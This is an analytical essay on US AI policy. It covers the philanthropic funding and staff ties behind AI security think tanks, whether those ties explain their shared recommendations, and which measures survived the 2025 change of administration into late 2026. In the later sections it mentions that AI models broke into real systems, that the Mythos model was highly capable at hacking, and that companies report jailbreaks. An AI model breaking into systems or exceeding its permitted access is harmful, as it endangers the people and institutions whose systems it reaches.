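| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $11.5 million | April 2025 | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $187 million. The full amount is higher because the table leaves out earlier grants to CSET and IAPS.

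The recipients depend on this money to different degrees. CSET got almost all its early funding from Open Philanthropy, and it reports total funding of more than $100 million for 2019–2025. Good Ventures supplied nearly 80% of the grants that Grantable records for RAND, but that figure excludes government contracts, which provide most of RAND's income. IFP's grants came from Open Philanthropy's innovation policy programme, not its AI risk programme.

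RAND names its donors in its reports on AGI. Its Robot Insurgency report lists eight, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Company money is harder to trace than foundation money. An American private foundation has to publish its grants, but a think tank doesn't have to name its donors. Donor-advised funds, which manage giving for other people, can also hide where money came from. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, two such funds gave Horizon $10.9 million in 2024. So philanthropic ties probably look stronger than corporate ones partly because they are easier to see.

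The two kinds of money also overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to charity to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, their founders and staff may become much larger donors. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that budgets for examining AI companies would then fall whenever those companies lost value.

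### The people

Jason Matheny links the two networks. He served on Schmidt's commission, was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. He and Schmidt co-wrote the December 2024 Hoover essay, the earliest of the ten reports, with two others. He has also sat on Horizon's board and, for about three months in late 2023, on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

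Open Philanthropy made several of its gifts to RAND for Matheny to spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* explains that Matheny's past work had impressed the funder. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended that gift, had also handled grants to CSET and CNAS, and was on Anthropic's board in 2023. Open Philanthropy said at the time that he had no financial interest in the company.

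Ben Buchanan followed part of the same career path. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan went on to play an important part in designing the administration's limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep.

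Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The records partly support him. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than donors paid for his work. The documents show that an official hired a former colleague, but they don't show that a donor chose the policy.

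Horizon's fellowships are closer to what the critics fear, because Horizon itself can pay people who work in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators leading work on AI bills with majority leader Chuck Schumer. One Senate fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

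The Examiner later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows stay on in permanent government jobs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees such moves as a benefit. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the experts philanthropy supports "could then get hired by the regulators down the line".

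The best evidence of direct influence on policy concerns President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for the section that required developers to report safety tests. Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had testified to senators six weeks before the order. Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to senators (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* notes that Alstott and Matheny had worked together in the White House before joining RAND.

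A RAND spokesperson said RAND had contributed initial recommendations for some of the policy's provisions. Even by that account, RAND helped write the policy. But think tanks exist to influence policy, so this doesn't show that a funder told RAND what to recommend.

### What the critics think the network wants

Many people in this network have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and often treats advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Its critics disagree about its aims. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that it draws attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses it of promoting an arms race. Cruz argues that large AI companies use it to get rules that keep out competitors.

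The broadest accusation came in November 2025 from David Sacks, the White House adviser, who said a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the groups are more fragmented than this suggests, and that the public worries more about cheating and lost jobs than about extinction.

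Narrower complaints are more convincing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thinks congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, wants full disclosure of where fellows come from. Both rules seem reasonable, though the first would keep many AI specialists from the work Congress needs them for.

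An episode from April 2023 shows why disclosure matters. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, and Alstott emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said about 40 congressional staff had seen it, stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said Alstott made that request because the proposal wasn't final.

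### The replies

RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. It requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and puts its reports through peer review. CSET told Politico it has complete discretion over its research and advice, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs or promote particular policies. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but it also welcomed ideological diversity. Some fellows have since published essays against heavy AI regulation.

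Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, also argues that government has too few experts of its own. He told Politico that in an ideal world, permanent staff would do this work and fellowships would be unnecessary. The government's hiring problems over the past few years make his argument plausible.

These replies are a good answer to the claim that donors dictate conclusions, for which the critics offer little evidence, but a weaker answer to the possibility that donors choose people who already agree with them. A funder that admires Matheny's judgement and lets him pick the projects has no need to interfere. Peer review can't correct this either, because it can catch bad arguments in a report but can't make up for reports that were never written for lack of money.

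Think tanks can also have their own interest in a measure. In 2024 RAND and METR obtained about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, for a joint project on testing AI for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The money came from a different group of donors, but both organisations would gain if governments took testing more seriously.

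Supporters of lighter regulation have plenty of money too. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported in April 2026 that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates since launching about eight months earlier. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million.

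The grants in the table average less than $30 million a year, so the industry side is raising money much faster. But Leading the Future spends on elections, so while its size shows that Open Philanthropy's grantees don't dominate AI politics, it is weak evidence of who dominates the writing of technical reports.

### Do grantees recommend the same things?

Five of the ten reports come from organisations in the grants table: Mitre's testimony for RAND, the two CNAS reports, Rosen and Covino's report for IAPS, and the IFP report. If a shared funder explained the agreement, these five should back more of the six measures than the other five do, and the measures they back should be similar.

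The five grantee reports make as many recommendations in total as the other five, with 13 "recommended" marks in each group. The grantee reports also differ from one another, with individual totals of zero, zero, two, five and six. The two groups recommend compute, evaluation, early access and alignment funding equally often. Four of the other reports recommend weight security, compared with two of the grantee reports.

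Government talent is the exception. Three reports from grantees recommend it, compared with one from the rest. It is also the measure most likely to create jobs for the people these funders train, so the critics may be right here, although a difference of two reports could easily be chance.

Two more reports arguably belong in the grantee group. Matheny co-wrote the Hoover essay, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, directs the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Moving both reports gives the grantee group an average of 2.6 measures per report, against 2.7 for the remaining three. The comparison would still not detect any influence that reached both groups, for example if everyone had read the same RAND study of weight security.

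In 2023 Matheny, Alstott and Paul Scharre of CNAS all supported licences for advanced AI, yet licensing is not one of the recurring measures. If a network of shared funders and staff had spread a standard list, it would presumably have included licensing. Authors may have dropped it because they expected the Trump administration to reject it, in which case their audience affected the list more than their funders did.

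Grantees also disagree about the contested proposals. IFP wants joint guidelines with China, CNAS wants preparations to stop China or steal its technology, and Frelinger and Mueller of RAND would rather avoid an all-out race.

Schmidt's projects don't agree with one another either. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they variously said it was too soon to judge a crash programme, called for one, and warned that an attempt to gain dominance would invite sabotage.

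Shared funding does seem to help ideas spread in smaller ways. IFP and IAPS, the two institutes that give the same budget figure for CAISI, are both grantees. Funding probably also explains why there are so many reports on AGI and security, since several of these institutes would be much smaller without it. It explains much less about which measures the reports recommend.

### Agreement from outside the network

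The America First Policy Institute is a good test case because its reasons differ so much from those of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Its brief on AI readiness praises deregulation and calls for agencies to adopt AI faster. It argues that a small office of analysts could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years ago, allowing the government to remove obstacles to new power supplies sooner.

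It still recommends three of the six measures: more AI experts in government, more secure computing for sensitive work, and a larger CAISI with a legal mandate that would protect it from political turnover. To bring in experts, it proposes spending $100 million on a part-time technology reserve at the Pentagon and letting each agency hire up to 20 specialists outside the normal rules. It even recommends that agencies make more use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law Cruz accused the Biden administration of misusing.

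Conservative institutes can also have ties to the network. The Heritage Foundation, for example, has hosted a Horizon fellow. The America First writers may also have read the other reports. But they had to persuade a very different readership, so their support for CAISI is more informative than another endorsement from IFP or IAPS.

OpenAI's support is weaker evidence. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026) calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, which would require both evaluation capacity and early access. OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting this. An official test could reassure customers, and the blueprint also asks for "harmonized frameworks", which would spare the company from following different rules in different places. OpenAI is also not entirely separate from the funders, since Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million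 in 2017, when it was a non-profit. Still, companies usually have little reason to invite inspection, so the endorsement is still some evidence.

Britain has put most of the measures into practice, but it isn't an independent comparison. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI in February 2025. Open Philanthropy has also given $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments.

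Canada's government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 and has promised up to C$2 billion for domestic computing. It may have been copying Britain and the United States, as governments often do. But the 2025 workshop in Ottawa clearly backed only one of the six measures, so people writing for Canada's government did not reproduce Washington's list.

The strongest evidence against the funding explanation is the age of the recommendations. JASON recommended expert officials, shared compute and better testing in 2017, two years before Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's grantees didn't invent these ideas, though they may have helped to keep them in circulation.

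### How many independent sources are there?

If ten people report a fire, but eight of them heard about it from the same two neighbours, there are fewer than ten witnesses. Statisticians use a simple formula for a similar problem in surveys:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between ten reports is 0.1, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), they carry about as much information as five independent reports. At 0.2 they are equivalent to between three and four, and at 0.5 to fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation between these reports, but even weak ties would greatly reduce the evidence a long list provides.

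A cruder method is to merge linked reports into groups. The five grantee reports form one group, and the three reports linked to Schmidt form another. Gladstone AI, which published Harris and Harris's study, and the Federation of American Scientists count separately because neither appears in the grants table. A group counts as supporting a measure if any of its reports recommends it.

| Measure | Reports, of 10 | Groups, of 4 | Further support |
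|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI talent | 4 | 2 | America First Policy Institute |
| Government compute | 4 | 3 | America First Policy Institute |
| Evaluation capacity | 6 | 4 | America First Policy Institute, OpenAI |
| Early access | 2 | 2 | OpenAI |
| Weight security | 6 | 3 | |
| Alignment and interpretability funding | 4 | 3 | |

The count of four groups is approximate. It would rise if IFP and CNAS reach their conclusions separately, as their disagreements suggest. Matheny's work with Schmidt may also be a reason to merge the first two groups. The recommendations on talent and early access would then each have the support of only one group among the ten reports.

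Evaluation capacity has the strongest support by either method. All four groups recommend it, and so do a conservative institute that wants less regulation and a company whose own models the government would test. As many reports recommend weight security, but they come from fewer independent sources.

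## What survived the 2025 change of US administration?

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with advisers who thought Joe Biden's AI policy burdened American companies. They had little reason to defer to the institutes that had advised Biden, so their choices help show whether the recurring measures appeal to people outside that circle. The new administration revoked Biden's main AI order on its first day, but it kept four of the six measures in some form. It went further than Biden on several of them after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington in spring 2026.

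### What Biden left behind

Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required any company building a sufficiently powerful model to tell the government about its training plans, its safety test results, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

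The duty covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, unless officials changed the thresholds. It also covered computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the main threshold in about 12 days. Horizon, the academic supercomputer in Texas, is a fifth as fast. The rule therefore mainly affected the largest AI companies. It gave officials information but no power to stop a release.

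A year later, the White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It touches on all six recurring measures. It required the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary testing of frontier models and, within 180 days, to try to test at least two before their release. The NSA and the Energy Department were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. When planning new computing facilities, agencies had to consider whether they would need to run large AI models. They also had to revise their hiring rules and speed up security clearances where appropriate.

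NSM-25 treats model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for others to recreate or use a model. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose such artifacts. Agencies also had to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, which could include interpretability.

### Six months of decisions

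Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that the repeal itself had little practical effect, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden gave them. That is fair for one-off tasks such as writing guidelines, but companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", and the repeal ended that requirement.

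The Council also suggested that Trump might cut only NSM-25's regulatory and reporting requirements and keep the rest, because the memorandum already promoted American leadership in AI. NSM-25 did remain formally in force for the first 16 months of the new administration.

The January orders left the AI Safety Institute's future open until 3 June, when the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's stated role changed much less than the new name and this complaint suggest. Biden had made it the government's "primary" point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and NIST (2025) used almost the same phrase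 for CAISI.

Outsiders disagreed about what the renaming meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie saw the core mission as unchanged. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

NSM-25 wanted the institute to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, for "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, for threats to privacy and civil rights. Lutnick's list, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), consisted of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", plus foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. So MacKenzie is right about what the body does, but Carvao is also right that some of its subjects changed, since Lutnick's list omits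 discrimination and models that act on their own.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a note for the law firm's clients, describes the plan's goals as non-binding. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability, evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought many of the provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. It expected more trouble over the proposed limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI rules and the requirement that federal agencies buy only "objective" language models.

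Congress was also preparing for more advanced AI before Mythos appeared. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, a section of the annual defence act reproduced by AGORA, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy defence secretary and several of the most senior military officers.

### The reversal of spring 2026

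Mythos led the White House to reconsider whether the government should review models before release. In early May Goldman reported that the administration was considering an executive order on such reviews. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that models should be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so Hassett was describing licensing, which Trump's advisers had criticised Biden for moving towards.

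Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was milder than that because it made early access voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order. But Biden's order made companies report on their own tests, while Trump's lets officials examine the model itself if the company agrees. When Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, the government used export controls, a step Biden's reporting rule would not have allowed. As far as is publicly known, the Trump administration has interfered with the release of American models far more than Biden's did.

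On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads this as a change in priority from governing AI carefully to adopting it quickly. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC has a point about the guardrails. NSM-25 had required a framework that banned some military and intelligence uses of AI and set minimum checks for others, such as testing for bias and keeping an annual inventory. NSPM-11 calls for a new governance policy but specifies much less of its content.

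On the recurring measures, though, the Trump White House is often more specific than Biden's was. Some of its instructions also closely resemble what the think tanks had requested:

- The government's personnel office must start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The Institute for Law & AI had republished a proposal for such a reserve, written seven months earlier.
- Officials must draw up a plan for highly secure AI computing facilities and a test range for national security uses.
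- Security agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. These may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint attack exercises, all of which Nevo had asked for.
- Agencies must update their buying procedures so that their staff get models as capable as those the public can use.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasises protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The push for faster adoption extends to top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relays a report that Cyber Command and the NSA have formed a joint task force to put companies' models on them.

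NSPM-11 doesn't mention CAISI. Trump didn't address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, and it assigns the work on testing methods to the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence. This is partly because NSPM-11 mainly covers AI that security agencies use themselves, which Biden also left to those agencies. But Biden's NSM-25 also gave a large role to the civilian institute that is now CAISI. Government testing survived the change of administration more securely than CAISI, which supporters of testing most want to strengthen.

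### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they would largely police themselves. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy, which he called the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, who is the chair, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, whose office runs the Tech Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of these six comes from the Commerce Department.

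The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting and instead asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". Something close to the subject of autonomous models was therefore back on the government's agenda sixteen months after Lutnick left it off CAISI's list. The most likely reason is that models had broken into real systems over the summer.

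Michael is also building a system through which AI companies would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The system partly replaces the reporting that Trump ended in January 2025, but it is mostly for incidents, whereas companies had to send Biden's officials information about training and testing before anything had gone wrong. The new system's legal force is also doubtful, since Trump has called the companies' accord "morally binding" rather than legally binding.

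### The six measures at three dates

The table separates what governments ordered or announced from the money they named for it. "Before Mythos" means early 2026.

| Measure | Under Biden | Before Mythos | December 2026 | Money named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI talent | Orders to revise hiring rules and speed up clearances | Large staff losses in 2025, then the new Tech Force | About 500 Tech Force engineers; orders for a reserve of outside experts | No separate sum in either memorandum |
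| Government compute | Shared research computing; orders to plan for large models | Research computing continues; Genesis Mission begins | First Genesis machine running; plan for secure facilities | Over $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis |
| Evaluation capacity | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute; classified tests elsewhere | Tests continue under CAISI, with a shorter list of risks | CAISI agreements with five companies; secret NSA benchmark | Up to $10 million for the testing body in 2024, and again in January 2026 |
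| Early access | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two agreements | Voluntary scheme of up to 30 days, with pressure behind it | None |
| Weight security | Compulsory reports on protection; checks on foreign investment | No compulsory reports; NSM-25 still in force | Order for security partnerships with willing companies | None |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Orders to give safety research priority | Action Plan item; AI Forge workshop | AI Forge open to proposals | Up to $1.5 million per project in AI Forge's first round |

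Government compute, evaluation, interpretability research and a limited form of early access all survived independently of Mythos, though not all in the same way. Lutnick disliked the AI Safety Institute's name and part of its purpose, but still decided that the government should test models. The Action Plan also included interpretability. Both were deliberate decisions by people who had reasons to decide otherwise. Weight security survived in a weaker sense, since NSM-25's passages on it may have lasted until 2026 only because nobody had got round to replacing them.

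On talent, the administration first pushed out thousands of technology staff and then started the Tech Force to recruit new ones. It seems to have found out for itself that it needed technologists. This is decent evidence for hiring technologists in general, but weaker evidence for hiring experts on frontier AI.

Three measures appeared only after Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking: an organised early-access scheme, an order for security partnerships with companies, and an order for a reserve of experts. The new officials adopted them in response to that particular danger, so they should not be counted as having survived the change of government. The early-access scheme's benchmark reflects this origin, since it covers only cyber capabilities.

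The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused all three. NSPM-11 is long enough that agencies may have been working on it before Anthropic announced the model. The evidence is strongest for early access, since Hassett named Mythos when explaining why the White House wanted a process for releases.

The AI Safety Institute's supporters could say that Mythos proved them right, because an administration that had belittled their concerns came to share them within about a year. This argument is persuasive for testing, which is meant to prepare the government for surprises, because the existing agreements and staff let CAISI expand its work quickly in May 2026.

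### What the new government dropped

**Compulsory reporting** was the clearest loss. Trump ended the reporting duty on developers and an instruction to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The duty on developers would have become more useful with time, because public estimates put the largest models of 2025 several times above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

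Biden's policy on **foreign talent** also has no successor. Under NSM-25, helping highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States was a national security priority, and three departments had to use every legal means to do so. Trump's NSPM-11 does not mention immigration. This omission makes the talent measure harder to carry out, given how many researchers at American labs are foreign.

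**Chip controls** are harder to judge. The Commerce Department has authorised sales of advanced chips, equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, arguing that the sales would promote American dominance in AI. These licences are not a general change of policy, and they are little evidence of how the administration will treat sales to China. But officials are using these exports to spread American technology, whereas IFP would rather use restrictions to widen the country's lead in compute. In the sample of ten reports, as many backed chip controls as backed government compute. The administration loosened chip controls, at least for these buyers, and put billions into government compute, so a recommendation's popularity among think tanks was a poor guide to whether the administration would adopt it.

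The government can carry out the measures that survived, such as testing models, buying computers and funding research, without forcing companies to do anything they don't want to do. The measures that were dropped either imposed duties on companies or expressed values that the new officials rejected. The surviving measures may therefore have lasted because they required very little of anyone with the power to object, rather than because they are robust.

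### Words outlasted money

A measure can also survive on paper without the funding it needs. Congress set the same $10 million ceiling on funding for the testing body under both presidents, although the models it had to test became far more capable. IFP thinks the job needs more than eight times that amount.

The June 2026 documents didn't change this. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury, which must lead the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget. NSPM-11 sets many deadlines of 90 or 120 days but specifies no funding amounts. Its computing plan and its research on controllable AI depend on Congress providing the money.

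Government compute is the exception, but Genesis received most of its budget in the hope of faster scientific progress. AI Forge might be the only measure for which the new administration clearly increased spending for reasons of AI security, and it had no active projects in August 2026.

### The same proposals in new words

Think tanks adapted quickly. The day after Trump's order of 23 January 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the AI Safety Institute needed strengthening "to enable American AI leadership". The word "leadership" also appeared in the titles of Trump's order and Biden's earlier memorandum.

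CNAS published annotated versions of both administrations' main AI documents. In October 2024 it introduced NSM-25 as an attempt to balance advanced AI "with national security and human rights". Nine months later it introduced the Action Plan as an effort to maintain "U.S.-led global technological dominance". Both descriptions are accurate, so the difference between them reflects a change in the government's language more than a change in CNAS's own views.

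*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS published in November 2025, is better evidence. Its title is a reply to a speech in which Vance warned that too much caution would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. Egan and colleagues call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", and promise several times that their proposals won't burden companies. They still want a strong testing body, better information from developers and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. In 2023 Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, had supported licences for advanced AI. By late 2025 compulsory measures had moved from the main proposal to the fallback, though Scharre and Egan's team may simply hold different views.

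If reports recommend the same measures because they share an audience, we should expect their stated reasons to change when the audience does. This isn't necessarily cynical, because good testing serves both public safety and American competitiveness, and a writer may sensibly lead with the reason the reader cares about. A recommendation is doubtful when the reason for it changes and nothing else does. If the aim is now to beat China, for example, CAISI should probably spend more of its time on Chinese models, and it has done some of this with its assessment of Kimi K3.

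### How hard was the test?

The change of government tested whether strategies satisfy people with different values, which is only half of what Lempert and colleagues mean by robustness. It didn't test the other half, whether strategies work across different futures, because Trump's officials had different values from Biden's but expected a similar future. Neither government planned for AI to disappoint. NSM-25 says that the forces behind recent progress in AI "show little sign of abating" and that the United States risks losing ground to its competitors, and Trump's Action Plan calls the situation a race.

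The two administrations also had much more in common than their rhetoric suggests. CAISI inherited the AI Safety Institute's staff, its place within NIST and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the same members of Congress voted on its budget, and the same think tanks offered advice. JASON and NSCAI had proposed several of the ideas before Biden's order. Officials may also have kept inherited offices only to avoid the trouble of closing them.

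This evidence comes from one change of government in one country. It happened while AI was improving fast enough to make it hard to call the risks imaginary, and the measures at stake were cheap. A much harder test would be whether CAISI could survive a president who thought that AI had stalled, or whether Congress would still support testing if it cost $84 million a year.
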